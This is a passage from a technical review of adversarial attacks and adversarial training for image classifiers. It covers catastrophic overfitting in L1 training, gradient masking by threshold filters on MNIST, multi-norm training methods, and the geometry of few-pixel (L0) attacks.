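At first the network resisted both SLIDE, the attack used in training, and L1-APGD. After about 4,000 parameter updates, each on one batch of images, its accuracy under L1-APGD fell close to 0%, while its accuracy under SLIDE stayed high. The same thing happened on the test images, so a researcher who tested the network only with SLIDE would not have noticed the failure.

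This is catastrophic overfitting, as in FGSM training, but it happened with a ten-step attack, even though researchers had treated multi-step attacks as the safe alternative to FGSM. Starting from the original image, ten SLIDE steps can change at most 310 coordinates. Each step moves all its chosen coordinates by the same amount, so the network only had to resist changes of that type.

SLIDE and L1-APGD are both first-order attacks on the same threat set, yet the network was robust to SLIDE and defenceless against L1-APGD. SLIDE is a poor version of PGD for this set because of its fixed sparsity and two-stage projection, as a defender of the universality claim could point out. But it was one of the two versions in use at the time, and the network's accuracy under SLIDE did not reveal the problem.

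Croce and Hein then trained with ten-step L1-APGD, starting the attack at 5% of the coordinates (about 154) instead of the 20% they use for evaluation. In a ten-step run, the attack readjusts its sparsity and step size after every step, so two images in the same batch can receive perturbations of quite different sparsity.

The network was a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, with softplus units, a smooth version of ReLUs. It trained for 100 epochs with random crops and flips of the images. The collapse did not occur, and the network classified 87.1% of unaltered test images correctly and had a robust accuracy of 60.3% at radius 12 under L1-AutoAttack.

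Because the network was trained on L1-APGD, attacks of other kinds are the more important check. B&B with ten restarts left 59.9% robust accuracy, and the five older attacks together left 59.7%, 0.6 points less than L1-AutoAttack. Croce and Hein attributed this difference to slight overfitting to their own attack. The network showed none of the usual symptoms of gradient masking. The gradient-free Square Attack left 71.8%, far more than the gradient attacks. Robust accuracy fell steadily as the radius grew, from 70.6% at radius 8 to 60.3% at radius 12, and a single run of L1-APGD at radius 16 left 50.6%.

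SLIDE could also train a network without a collapse if each step updated 5% of the coordinates instead of 1%, but the final robust accuracy was then only around 50%, about ten points below that of the network trained on L1-APGD. Croce and Hein attribute this to SLIDE being a weaker attack on most models when it updates more than 1% of the coordinates. The 1% setting that made training collapse is thus usually the strongest one for evaluation.

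### Earlier signs of trouble

Several researchers had trouble with L1 training before 2021. Maini and colleagues found that training a CIFAR-10 network on L1 PGD alone caused severe gradient masking, and the network's robust accuracy at radius 12 was below 8%. Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Defending Multiple Adversarial Perturbations via Gated Batch Normalization*, trained a network on L1 PGD and then tested it with B&B, which more than halved the robust accuracy measured with L1 PGD. Tramèr and Boneh had noticed that SLIDE with a fixed share of coordinates led to overfitting. They drew the share at random and ran 20 steps instead of 10, which doubles the attack's computation.

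Training on a weak L1 attack, which gave a result below 8%, produced less L1 robustness than training on a strong L2 attack. Croce and Hein tested three CIFAR-10 networks that other researchers had trained only on L2 perturbations. Under L1-AutoAttack at radius 12, the networks' robust accuracy was between 24.0% and 31.0%.

Some of this follows from the overlap between the threat sets. Suppose an attacker spreads an L1 budget of 12 evenly over $n$ coordinates. Each coordinate changes by $12/n$, so the Euclidean length of the change is

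$$\sqrt{n \cdot (12/n)^2} = \frac{12}{\sqrt{n}}$$

An L1 change spread evenly over $n$ coordinates has an L2 norm of at most 0.5, the standard L2 radius on CIFAR-10, once $n$ reaches 576. L2 training therefore covers these changes. Ten steps of SLIDE from the original image cannot produce any of them, because they change at most 310 coordinates.

Both Maini and colleagues and Liu and colleagues got their highest L1 robustness by training against several norms at once. Maini and colleagues compared a few ways of doing so, with radii of 0.03 for L∞, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. Their AVG method runs a separate PGD attack for each norm and trains on all three resulting images. Their own proposal, multi steepest descent (MSD), combines the norms inside a single attack. At every step, it computes the steepest ascent step for each norm $p$, projects each result onto the ball for that norm, and keeps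 the candidate with the highest loss:

$$\delta^{t+1} = \arg\max_{\delta_p} \; L(\theta, x + \delta_p, y), \qquad \delta_p = \Pi_p\left(\delta^t + v_p^t\right), \quad p \in \{\infty, 2, 1\}$$

A perturbation can begin with a dense L∞ step and continue with a sparse L1 step. Maini and colleagues reported that the MSD network correctly classified 47.0% of CIFAR-10 test images when the attacker could use any of the three norms, compared with 40.6% for simpler combinations.

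The L2 and L∞ examples are dense, which may explain why the weak L1 attack did not ruin these networks. The network has to resist changes to hundreds or thousands of coordinates as well as changes to a few, so it cannot lower its training loss by becoming robust only to sparse perturbations. Neither group ran an experiment to isolate this effect.

### Reported and re-measured accuracy

Croce and Hein compared published L1 accuracy figures with their own measurements under L1-AutoAttack, on 1,000 test images at radius 12. They included the two networks of Maini and colleagues and one from *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (Madaan and colleagues, 2021), which was also trained against several norms. They also included two methods for L∞ robustness that teach a network to give similar representations to altered versions of the same image. Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020) proposed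 one in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, and Xu and Yang (2020) proposed the other in *Adversarial Momentum-Contrastive Pre-Training*.

The table groups these networks by what they trained on and adds the two L1-trained networks described above that were tested against both the training attack and a stronger one. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Network | Original robust accuracy | Re-measured robust accuracy |
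|---|---|---|---|
| Weak L1 attack only | Croce and Hein, 1% SLIDE | high under SLIDE | close to 0 under L1-APGD |
| Weak L1 attack only | Liu and colleagues, L1 PGD | measured with L1 PGD | less than half the original under B&B |
| Several norms | Maini and colleagues, AVG | 54.0 | 46.8 |
| Several norms | Maini and colleagues, MSD | 53.0 | 46.5 |
| Several norms | Madaan and colleagues | 55.0 | 51.9 |
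| No L1 training | Xu and Yang | 59.63 | 7.6 |
| No L1 training | Kim, Tack and Hwang (retrained copy) | 81.18 | 15.1 |

The networks trained on several norms lost between 3.1 and 7.2 points, so they were robust, but somewhat less than their developers had reported. The MSD network's L1 accuracy alone is now about as low as the 47.0% that Maini and colleagues reported for all three norms combined. Madaan and colleagues' paper gives a smaller radius of 2000/255 for the 55.0% figure, but they told Croce and Hein that the figure corresponds to radius 12.

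Tramèr and Boneh used the Pointwise Attack as a gradient-free check, as did Maini and colleagues, but it was too weak to reveal the gap. Schott and colleagues had originally designed it for L0 changes. On the AVG network it left 77.4% accuracy, while the L1 version of Square Attack left 68.4%. An evaluator who compared PGD with the Pointwise Attack to look for masked gradients could have missed them.

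The two networks with the largest drops in the table were not trained for L1. Their drops show that the L1 attack in the original evaluations was weak, and have no bearing on whether L1 training works. Their training gave no reason to expect much L1 robustness, and the re-measured figures are ordinary for L∞ training. Two other L∞-trained networks in the same comparison kept 4.9% and 8.3%. The retrained copy of the Kim network classifies 81.9% of unaltered images correctly, so an attack that leaves 81.18% would have succeeded on almost no images.

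Another weakness of the Kim comparison is that the 81.18% and the 15.1% describe different networks. The original researchers could not release their networks for privacy reasons, so Croce and Hein retrained three variants with the published code and used the one with the highest L1 robustness. That variant matched the original robust accuracy but not the clean accuracy. Still, a difference between two training runs is unlikely to explain a gap of 66 points.

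### What the network overfits to

Croce and Hein said they had no final explanation for the collapse. They hypothesized that standard L1 PGD generates perturbations of roughly the same sparsity, so training never explores the full threat set. L1-APGD adjusts the sparsity for each image, which would prevent the network from specializing.

In *Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against l1 Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (2023), Jiang, Liu and colleagues found that catastrophic overfitting is more likely in L1 training than in L2 or L∞ training. They attributed this to coordinate descent, their name for steps that move only the $K$ coordinates with the largest gradient entries. SLIDE and L1-APGD both take such steps. They argued that these steps strongly bias the attack towards sparse perturbations, and that a network can overfit to those perturbations and become vulnerable to relatively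 dense attacks.

The two explanations are similar but predict different results. If the problem is a lack of variety, training with any fixed number of coordinates should be dangerous. If the problem is sparsity, a larger fixed number should be safe. The SLIDE experiment with 5% of the coordinates favours sparsity, because the share was fixed, as in the 1% run, but training did not collapse. Croce and Hein reported changing only the number of coordinates, so this is the cleanest available evidence on the cause.

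The result of Maini and colleagues points the same way, though less firmly. Their L1 attack updates a random 5 to 20 coordinates per step, which is sparser than SLIDE at 1%. If they used the same attack for pure L1 training, the network saw varied perturbations and still ended below 8%. Random shares helped Tramèr and Boneh, which fits either explanation if some steps were denser, and the extra ten steps may also have helped.

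Networks that did not collapse show a weaker form of the same effect. When Croce and Hein varied the share of coordinates that SLIDE updates, the three networks for which 3% was the most damaging share had all seen L1 examples in training. For the eight networks without L1 training, the most damaging share was never above 1%. On the network trained with L1-APGD, accuracy under SLIDE was 74.5% when the attack updated 0.1% of coordinates, 66.6% at 1%, 64.4% at 3% and 65.7% at 10%. Training against L1 attacks seems to protect a network best against the sparsest changes, so the attacker does better by spreading the budget over more coordinates.

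Jiang and colleagues tested their explanation by building a training attack without coordinate descent. Their method, Fast-EG-l1, takes a single step along the whole gradient, as in an L2 attack, and then projects onto the L1 ball:

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_{\varepsilon_{\text{train}}}\left(\delta + \alpha \, \frac{\nabla L}{\|\nabla L\|_2}\right), \qquad \alpha = \sqrt{\varepsilon}, \quad \varepsilon_{\text{train}} = 2\varepsilon$$

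No coordinate can change by more than 1, so the squared changes sum to no more than the absolute changes, which sum to at most $\varepsilon$. So the Euclidean length of an allowed perturbation is at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. At radius 12, that is about 3.46, the length of a perturbation that takes twelve coordinates from black to full brightness. The step size is therefore large enough for a single step to travel as far as the threat set extends in any direction.

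The gradient step changes every coordinate, and the projection then determines which changes remain. For example, with a gradient of (3, 2, 1), a radius of 1 and a step of Euclidean length 1, the step is about (0.80, 0.53, 0.27), which has an L1 norm of 1.60. Projecting it onto the L1 ball of radius 1 subtracts 0.20 from each entry and gives (0.60, 0.33, 0.07). All three coordinates change, and those with larger gradient entries change more. Coordinate descent with $K = 1$ would have given (1, 0, 0). In Fast-EG-l1, the gradient determines how many coordinates change, so there is no $K$ to choose.

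On CIFAR-10 at radius 12, training with Fast-EG-l1 gave a robust accuracy of 50.27% under AutoAttack and took 0.67 hours. Six other fast training methods, adapted to L1, gave between 31.84% and 48.35%. Training with multi-step Auto-PGD gave 55.77% but took 2.58 hours, almost four times as long. The order was the same on CIFAR-100 at radius 6, where Fast-EG-l1 reached 38.03%, the best of the other fast methods 36.46%, and Auto-PGD 42.18%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet at radius 72, Fast-EG-l1 reached 46.74%, about one percentage point more than the next-best fast method.

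None of the competing methods ended near 0%, so the final accuracies alone do not demonstrate a collapse. They do show that one-step L1 training usually produces a much weaker network, and that the dense step recovers some of the lost robustness. Coordinate descent alone cannot explain the weaker networks, because L1-APGD also uses it and produced the most robust network. Coordinate descent is harmful when it keeps producing very sparse perturbations, which L1-APGD avoids by starting with many coordinates and reducing the number gradually.

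The larger training radius also complicates the interpretation. Jiang and colleagues varied it while keeping the evaluation radius at 12:

| Training radius | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy at radius 12 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 69.70 | 38.15 |
| 18 | 78.35 | 48.85 |
| 24 | 76.14 | 50.27 |
| 30 | 72.77 | 49.63 |
| 36 | 70.05 | 48.10 |

When the training radius equaled the evaluation radius, the dense step gave 38.15%, hardly better than the 36.29% from FGSM with a random start. Doubling the training radius added 12 points. Clean accuracy was almost nine points lower at radius 12 than at radius 18, although training against smaller perturbations normally reduces clean accuracy less. Training at the smaller radius may have been unstable even without coordinate descent.

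The larger radius may still have helped by making the perturbations denser. On a CIFAR-10 image, a step along the whole gradient can have an L1 norm up to $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ times its L2 norm, so the projection removes most of the step and sets the smallest changes to zero. With a larger radius, it removes less and more coordinates stay nonzero. But the larger radius also makes the perturbations bigger, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

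Few-pixel training suggests another cause of the same failure. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, observed catastrophic overfitting in one-step training against L0 changes and traced it to poor choices of which pixels to change. An L1 attack also has to choose locations, so SLIDE may have failed partly because it kept ranking the same 31 coordinates highest. The L1 experiments did not test this.

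The evidence supports overfitting to sparse perturbations as the main cause of the SLIDE collapse, but it does not show that any single fixed sparsity level is enough to cause it. The evidence is thin, consisting of one controlled change to the SLIDE setting and comparisons between methods that differ in several ways at once.

### L1 robustness in 2026

Undefended networks have almost no L1 robustness, even at radii much smaller than 12. In October 2026, Shirian and colleagues reported that L1-APGD with a radius of 4 succeeded on 96.0% to 97.5% of the images that four undefended CIFAR networks had classified correctly. Against the network that Croce and Hein trained on L1-APGD, L1-AutoAttack with a radius of 12 succeeded on only 31% of the correctly classified images.

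The best-known figure for L1 training on CIFAR-10 is still the 60% that Croce and Hein obtained in 2021, and training details can move it by several points. Jiang and colleagues got 55.77% with Auto-PGD training at the same radius, about 4.5 points less. Longer training or the softplus units may account for the difference. *Sparse-PGD* (2024), a paper on few-pixel attacks, still described L1 adversarial training as slow to converge and unstable.

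It is hard to say how much models have improved since then, because no standard leaderboard tracks this. RobustBench, the usual ranking of robust image classifiers, relies on AutoAttack at a fixed radius. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, point out that the available benchmarks do not cover robustness to sparse perturbations, a category in which they include both L0 and L1 changes.

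The framework from Scionis and colleagues covers L1. It uses minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify an image. Let $d(x)$ be the size of the change that an attack finds for image $x$. The robust accuracy at radius $\varepsilon$ is then the share of images that the model classifies correctly and for which $d(x) > \varepsilon$. One run of the attack therefore gives robust accuracy at every radius, a curve they write as $\rho(\varepsilon)$.

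To judge an attack, they run a large pool of attacks on the same model and keep the smallest change that any of them finds for each image. The resulting curve, the attack frontier, is the lowest estimate of robust accuracy that the pool can provide. An attack's score compares the area under its own curve, $A$, with the area under the frontier, $A^*$:

$$\text{AOI} = \frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min} - A}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min} - A^*}$$

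AOI stands for attack optimality index, $\rho(0)$ is the clean accuracy, and $\varepsilon_{\min}$ is the radius at which the frontier reaches zero. Suppose a model has a clean accuracy of 0.8 and its frontier reaches zero at radius 30, so $\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min} = 24$. If the area under the frontier is 10 and the area under the attack's curve is 12, the attack scores $(24 - 12)/(24 - 10) = 12/14$, or about 0.86. A score of 1 means that the attack matches the pool at every radius. The pool may miss adversarial examples, so a score of 1 does not guarantee that the attack has found the true worst case.

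Scionis and colleagues then built ensembles of attacks under a limit on queries, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the model. A greedy algorithm starts with an empty ensemble and repeatedly adds a new attack or extends one already chosen, whichever raises the average score most per extra query. They compared the ensembles with AutoAttack on 13 CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models not used to build them. For L1, the 4,000-query ensemble matched or exceeded AutoAttack on 8 of the 13 models, and the 12,000-query ensemble did so on all 13.

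L1-AutoAttack can itself use about 9,000 queries on an image that survives every attack, based on the pass counts that Croce and Hein give for its components. The smaller ensemble did as well on most of the models with less than half of that maximum. The larger one uses somewhat more queries and sometimes finds smaller adversarial changes, so the L1 accuracies that researchers measured with L1-AutoAttack, including the 60.3%, may still be a little too high.

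The L1 results from 2021 also show that the choice of radius can affect which training method looks better. Under L1-AutoAttack at radius 8, the AVG network of Maini and colleagues and the network of Madaan and colleagues had nearly equal robust accuracy, at 60.3% and 60.6%. At radius 12 they were five points apart, at 46.8% and 51.9%. Under a single run of L1-APGD, AVG beat MSD at radius 12, by 50.4% to 49.7%, but MSD beat AVG at radius 16, by 40.9% to 38.9%. The differences between AVG and MSD are small for a test on 1,000 images.

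## MNIST models that hide their gradients from L1 attacks

On CIFAR-10, better steps and projections fixed most of the weakness in the L1 attacks. On MNIST, an attack that works well on ordinary networks can fail because the model's gradients give almost no information about which changes would help an L1 attacker. The best-known example is the classifier that Madry et al. trained with PGD on L∞ perturbations of radius 0.3. Their strongest attack within that radius, with 100 steps and 20 restarts, left the model with a robust accuracy of 89.3%.

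The same lab ran a public challenge to break the model, in which attackers could change each pixel by at most 0.3. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, dropped that limit and used EAD, the mixed L1 and L2 attack. They ran EAD on three undefended networks with the same architecture, then tested the altered digits on the robust model. Of 1,000 test digits, 94.5% fooled it, with an average L1 change of 34.3. Another EAD setting fooled it on 39.9%, with an average L1 change of 19.2. PGD examples made the same way needed an L∞ radius of 0.8 to fool it on 99.9%, and their average L1 change was 270.5.

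The model was therefore much less robust outside its L∞ threat set. But an L1 change of 34 can turn 34 of the 784 pixels from black to white. Even the smallest average L1 change that Sharma and Chen reported, 10.9, was above 10, the L1 radius that later work on MNIST used. Their attack also never used the robust model's gradients, so it could not show whether those gradients would help an attacker.

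### Attacks that need only the predicted label

Madry et al. used PGD to test their MNIST model against L2 perturbations and reported quite good accuracy even at radius 4.5, where the changes are large enough to confuse a person.

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, reached the opposite conclusion with attacks that use only the model's predicted label. They found L2 and L0 adversarial changes as small as those for undefended networks. One of their attacks, the Pointwise Attack, adds black and white specks to a digit until the model misclassifies it. It then goes through the changed pixels repeatedly, restoring each one it can without losing the misclassification, until it can restore no more. Another, the Boundary Attack, starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original while staying misclassified.

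Tramèr and Boneh compared both kinds of attack on networks they trained with the architecture of Madry et al. They tested 1,000 digits with an L1 radius of 10 and an L2 radius of 2, and ran the gradient attacks for 100 steps with 40 restarts. The table shows robust accuracy in percent. The "all" columns count a digit as broken if any attack in that norm succeeded, including some attacks without their own column. The last column covers all three norms, with an L∞ radius of 0.3.

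| Training | SLIDE (L1) | Pointwise (L1) | All L1 | PGD (L2) | Boundary (L2) | All L2 | All three norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 72.1 | 12.4 | 11.0 | 31.0 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| L∞ | 66.9 | 15.0 | 12.1 | 78.1 | 14.0 | 11.3 | 6.8 |
| L1 | 78.6 | 91.6 | 78.5 | 53.0 | 69.7 | 50.6 | 0.0 |
| L2 | 70.4 | 89.7 | 68.0 | 74.7 | 81.7 | 71.8 | 0.4 |
| Three norms, average | 66.3 | 68.6 | 53.9 | 77.7 | 64.6 | 58.3 | 49.9 |
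| Three norms, worst case | 72.1 | 69.6 | 62.6 | 75.7 | 59.7 | 56.0 | 52.4 |

On the undefended network, SLIDE is by far the stronger L1 attack, and the Pointwise Attack leaves 72.1% accuracy. On the L∞-trained network, the Pointwise Attack is stronger, leaving 15.0% accuracy compared with 66.9% under SLIDE. SLIDE's flaws, its fixed sparsity and two-stage projection, are the same on both networks, so they cannot explain the reversal. The L2 attacks show the same pattern, with 78.1% accuracy under PGD and 14.0% under the Boundary Attack.

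When all the L1 attacks are counted, the L∞-trained network has 12.1% accuracy and the undefended network has 12.4%. L∞ training gave the network no L1 robustness, but made it look robust when tested with a first-order attack.

### How a threshold filter hides the gradient

Madry et al. had already described the cause in an appendix, although they presented it as a source of robustness. The first layer of their network has 32 filters, and the trained model used only three of them. Each of the three had a single non-zero weight, so it did nothing but rescale each pixel and apply a threshold. Tramèr and Boneh give the approximate formulas for one of the published models. One filter computes

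$$z = \text{ReLU}(0.6\,(x - 0.3)) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x \le 0.3 \\ 0.6\,(x - 0.3) & \text{if } x > 0.3 \end{cases}$$

where $x$ is the brightness of one pixel. The second has the same threshold and a steeper slope, and the third has its threshold at 0.7.

Most pixels in an MNIST image are background, with a value of 0. An L∞ attacker with radius 0.3 can raise such a pixel to at most 0.3, and the filter still outputs 0. A pixel in the stroke of a digit, with value 1, can fall to 0.7, which lowers the filter's output from 0.42 to 0.24. The filter therefore removes every change to the background and shrinks changes to the stroke, which makes the network genuinely robust to L∞ attacks. Within the L∞ set, the large filters almost never switch on or off, so the loss is flat but smooth, and PGD can follow its gradient. A gradient-free L∞ attack left the network with 98.5% accuracy, compared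 with 91.1% under PGD, which is a sign that the gradients were not masked in that set.

An L1 attacker with a budget of 10 can raise ten background pixels from 0 to 1. Each one then raises the filter's output at its position from 0 to 0.42, as a stroke pixel would. But the filter's derivative is zero from $x = 0$ until the pixel passes 0.3, so the gradient at the original image contains almost no information about which background pixels would matter if they were bright. The other 29 filters still contribute to the gradient, but their weights are very small.

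The threshold also punishes an attacker who spreads the budget. Suppose an L1 attacker raises $n$ background pixels by $c$ each, with $nc = 10$. The total output of the filter is

$$n \cdot 0.6\,(c - 0.3) = 6\left(1 - \frac{0.3}{c}\right) \quad \text{for } c > 0.3$$

This is 0 for 33 pixels raised by 0.3, 2.4 for 20 pixels raised by 0.5, and 4.2 for 10 pixels raised by 1. Random restarts help little. A random start that spreads the whole budget evenly over the image changes each pixel by about 0.013, so every background pixel starts where the filter's derivative is zero.

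For L2 the same calculation gives a compromise. A radius of 2 allows $n$ changes of size $c$ with $nc^2 = 4$, and the filter's total output is largest when about 11 pixels rise by 0.6 each. That rise is again double the distance to the threshold, and PGD has no useful gradient for the first half of it.

Tramèr and Boneh checked the explanation by plotting the loss of the L∞-trained network around individual digits, along combinations of the direction PGD had found and the direction a gradient-free attack had found. The loss surface looked like a staircase, with flat areas separated by sharp steps. The gradient-free attack had found an adversarial example at right angles to the direction PGD explored. The paper shows one such plot for L1 and one for L2, so its argument rests more on the filter analysis than on the plots. Other researchers had suggested that L∞ training simply makes the gradients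 very small. Tramèr and Boneh objected that small gradients would also weaken PGD inside the L∞ set, where it works well.

Schott and colleagues reported that rounding every pixel to black or white before classification gives almost as much L∞ robustness on MNIST as adversarial training does. This is plausible because nearly all the pixels are already close to black or white, so a threshold at 0.5 would in principle protect them from any L∞ change below 0.5. Sharma and Chen found that adversarial training did not reach that limit in practice. When they retrained the network at a radius of 0.4, its accuracy was 11.35%, the same as predicting "1" for every test digit.

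Madry et al. also tried building the trained network's filters and other features into a new network by hand, without adversarial training. A simple PGD attack fooled the new network on every test image. The threshold filters are thus only part of what makes the trained network robust, and the later layers have to learn to use them.

### A gradient attack without a step size

A better gradient attack might cope with some masking. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, Croce and Hein (2019) proposed FAB, which they called robust to gradient masking and which became part of AutoAttack. At each step, FAB uses the class scores and their gradients to approximate the boundary between two classes by a flat surface. It then finds the points on that surface, within the pixel limits, that are nearest to the current image and to the original, and moves to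 a weighted average of the two points. If the model misclassifies the new image, FAB moves part of the way back towards the original and continues from there.

Croce and Hein proved that multiplying all the class scores by a positive constant does not change the result. This removes the masking caused by very confident classifiers, but it does not restore the gradient of a threshold filter, because zero multiplied by any constant is still zero.

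FAB could still have an advantage on the MNIST model because it has no fixed radius and steps as far as it estimates the boundary to be. In the L1 case, the nearest point on that boundary usually changes a few pixels all the way to black or white, which moves a background pixel past 0.3 in one step. But FAB still uses the gradient to choose the pixels, so it may pick the wrong ones.

### Training that rewards masking

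L∞ training doesn't target L1 changes, so an L∞-trained network's low L1 accuracy is not a failure of its training. The results for the networks that Tramèr and Boneh trained on all three norms are more troubling because that training included L1 and L2 attacks throughout. The version trained on the average loss over the three attacks had 49.9% robust accuracy against all attacks together, and the version trained on whichever attack had the highest loss had 52.4%.

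On the network trained on the average loss, SLIDE alone left 66.3% accuracy and the Pointwise Attack alone left 68.6%, but all the L1 attacks together left only 53.9%, so different attacks succeeded on different digits. An evaluation using only gradient attacks would have missed many of those failures. Tramèr and Boneh found that these networks had also learned threshold filters, which protect against L∞ changes and, as a side effect, mask the gradients that L1 and L2 attacks rely on.

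The MNIST model trained only on L1 attacks remained robust. Its accuracy was 78.6% under SLIDE, 91.6% under the Pointwise Attack, and 78.5% under all the L1 attacks together, so the gradient-free Pointwise Attack added almost nothing. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, accuracy collapsed under SLIDE. The 78.5% was measured with attacks available in 2019, which did not include L1-APGD. Maini and colleagues later trained their own MNIST network on L1 PGD and measured 70.0% accuracy with ten restarts of each attack, so the robustness appears to be real, though the exact figure depends on the attacks.

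Tramèr and Boneh concluded from the comparison that the L∞-trained network, because it masks its gradients, has a lower training loss against first-order L1 and L2 attacks than the networks trained on those attacks. If so, a network trained on L1 or L2 attacks would reach a lower training loss if it learned to mask its gradients.

Their table supports this for L2, where PGD left 78.1% accuracy on the L∞-trained network and 74.7% on the L2-trained one. It does not support it for L1, where the order is reversed and SLIDE left 66.9% on the L∞-trained network and 78.6% on the L1-trained one. The L1 claim could still be true, because the table gives test accuracy, and a network can have both a lower loss and a lower accuracy than another. But the published numbers offer no evidence for it, and the more detailed argument in the appendix covers only L2.

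The L2 result raises concern about the method. On MNIST, a network with threshold filters would score better on the PGD training objective than the network that L2 training found, but its accuracy under all L2 attacks is 11.3%, compared with 71.8% for the L2-trained network. L2 training produced a far more robust network because it ended in a worse local minimum of its own objective. Adding an L∞ attack to the training shifts the balance toward threshold filters, because they are a legitimate defense against L∞ perturbations.

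### How much of the loss is unavoidable

Masking may not explain the whole shortfall. A network that matched the table's best single-norm result for every norm would have a robust accuracy of at most 71.8% (the L2 result) against all three. Tramèr and Boneh's best network was almost 20 points below that. They also proved that, for some data, no classifier can resist both L∞ and L1 changes.

The example has two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. One strong feature $x_0$ equals $y$ with probability $p_0 \ge 1/2$. Many weak features follow a normal distribution with mean $y\eta$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is very small. An L∞ attacker with radius $2\eta$ can shift every weak feature from one class's mean to the other's. An L1 attacker with radius 2 can flip the strong feature.

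Take an input from class +1 after the L∞ attack, and one from class −1 after the L1 attack. Both have a strong feature that points to +1 and weak features that point to −1, and they follow exactly the same distribution. Any classifier must treat them alike, so what it gains on one it loses on the other. When the two classes are equally common, the accuracies under the two attacks add up to exactly 1:

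$$\Pr[f(x + r_\infty) = y] + \Pr[f(x + r_1) = y] = 1$$

Here $r_\infty$ and $r_1$ are the two perturbations. A classifier that always gives the same answer does equally well on average.

MNIST digits are not built like this, and a real image has many features between these extremes. The theorem shows that a trade-off is possible, but it does not establish how much of the 20 points comes from such a trade-off. Training differently on the same data can show how much of the loss was avoidable.

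### Combined steepest descent on MNIST

Maini and colleagues ran that test with multi steepest descent (MSD), which chooses among L∞, L2 and L1 steps at every iteration of one attack. They used the architecture of Madry et al. and the same three radii. They also trained their own versions of the two simpler strategies, AVG, which trains on the average loss, and MAX, which trains on the worst-case loss. They ran nearly every attack with ten restarts. The figures are robust accuracy in percent.

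| Training | PGD (L1) | Pointwise (L1) | All L1 | All L2 | All L∞ | All three norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 61.8 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 13.6 | 90.3 | 3.7 |
| AVG | 66.5 | 45.4 | 39.2 | 60.1 | 65.2 | 34.9 |
| MAX | 61.2 | 65.3 | 52.6 | 61.9 | 51.0 | 42.1 |
| MSD | 70.4 | 70.7 | 65.0 | 67.9 | 62.7 | 58.4 |

The MSD network kept 58.4% accuracy against all three norms, 16 points more than MAX. Its accuracy was almost the same under L1 PGD and the Pointwise Attack, whereas the AVG network's accuracy was 21 points lower under the Pointwise Attack than under L1 PGD. These results are consistent with MSD training causing less gradient masking.

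The simpler strategies were also hard to train. Maini and colleagues tried many combinations of step sizes, and nearly all the networks kept more than 50% accuracy against gradient attacks alone. Most of the drop in accuracy came when they added the Pointwise Attack. MAX exceeded 40% in only a tenth of the runs, while MSD exceeded 50% in about 40% of them. To get the MAX result in the table, they had to stop training after the fourth epoch, before the network became biased towards L∞ robustness. For AVG, they had to raise the L1 training radius from 10 to 12.

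Changing the relative step sizes of the three norms in MSD training could reduce the number of threshold filters and improve accuracy under the Pointwise Attack, but the filters of the MAX and AVG networks hardly changed with the step sizes. Threshold filters explain the L∞-trained model well, but counting them is a poor test for masking in other networks. Maini and colleagues cautioned that the number of threshold filters does not consistently predict masking, and that a network with more of them sometimes does better against gradient-free attacks.

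Maini and colleagues also compared MSD with the published results of Tramèr and Boneh, using a similar set of attacks without restarts. MSD kept 65.2% accuracy, compared with 52.4% and 49.9% for the older networks. They left out restarts because they believed Tramèr and Boneh had used none, but Tramèr and Boneh's paper lists 40 for the gradient attacks, so the comparison somewhat favors MSD. In the harder test, with restarts and more attacks, MSD kept 58.4%, which is still higher than either of the older figures.

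Tramèr and Boneh had suggested that MNIST would need alternatives to first-order adversarial training, such as training on gradient-free attacks, which takes a lot of compute, or extending methods that prove robustness. MSD, a first-order method, recovered a good part of the lost accuracy without either, but not all of it. In the experiments of Maini and colleagues, the best single-norm networks kept 90.3% accuracy against L∞ attacks, 70.0% against L1 and 69.2% against L2. A network that matched all three could have kept up to 69.2% against the three attacks together, about 11 points more than MSD.

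## Attacks that change only a few pixels

The L0 threat set limits how many pixels an attacker may change but not how much each one may change. The masked gradients of L∞-trained MNIST models also affect gradient attacks in this set. In *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2019) attacked the MNIST model of Madry et al. on 500 test digits, allowing 15 of the 784 pixels to change. The model's accuracy was 60.0% under a version of PGD and 0.0% under a search that used only the class scores.

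Masking explains that gap, but PGD also has trouble in the L0 set when the gradient is exactly right, because of the set's shape.

### A set made of many boxes

For an image $x$ and a budget of $k$ pixels, the threat set is

$$S(x) = \{\, x' : x' \text{ differs from } x \text{ in at most } k \text{ pixels}, \; 0 \le x'_j \le 1 \text{ for every pixel value } j \,\}$$

The set of images that differ from the original in at most $k$ pixels is not convex, unlike the L1, L2 and L∞ sets. If $k$ is 20, one allowed image can differ in pixels 1 to 20 and another in pixels 21 to 40. Their average differs in 40 pixels, so it falls outside the set.

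An L0 attack has to choose a support, meaning which pixels to change, and then the values to give them. Once the support is fixed, the second choice is easy to describe. The allowed values form a box, as in an L∞ attack with a very large radius, and sign steps followed by clipping suit a box well. The choice of support is the hard part. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so the number of supports of size 20 is

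$$\binom{1024}{20} \approx 5 \times 10^{41}$$

The threat set is a union of boxes, one for each choice of 20 pixels. Two boxes overlap only at images where at least one of each box's 20 pixels has its original value. So an attack that has already changed 20 pixels must restore one before it can change a new one, and restoring a useful pixel lowers the loss.

A problem with three pixels shows what this does to PGD. Let $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ be the changes to the pixels, each between 0 and 1, with at most two of them non-zero. The loss is

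$$L(z) = z_1 + 0.8\,z_2 + 0.7\,z_3 + 2\,z_2 z_3$$

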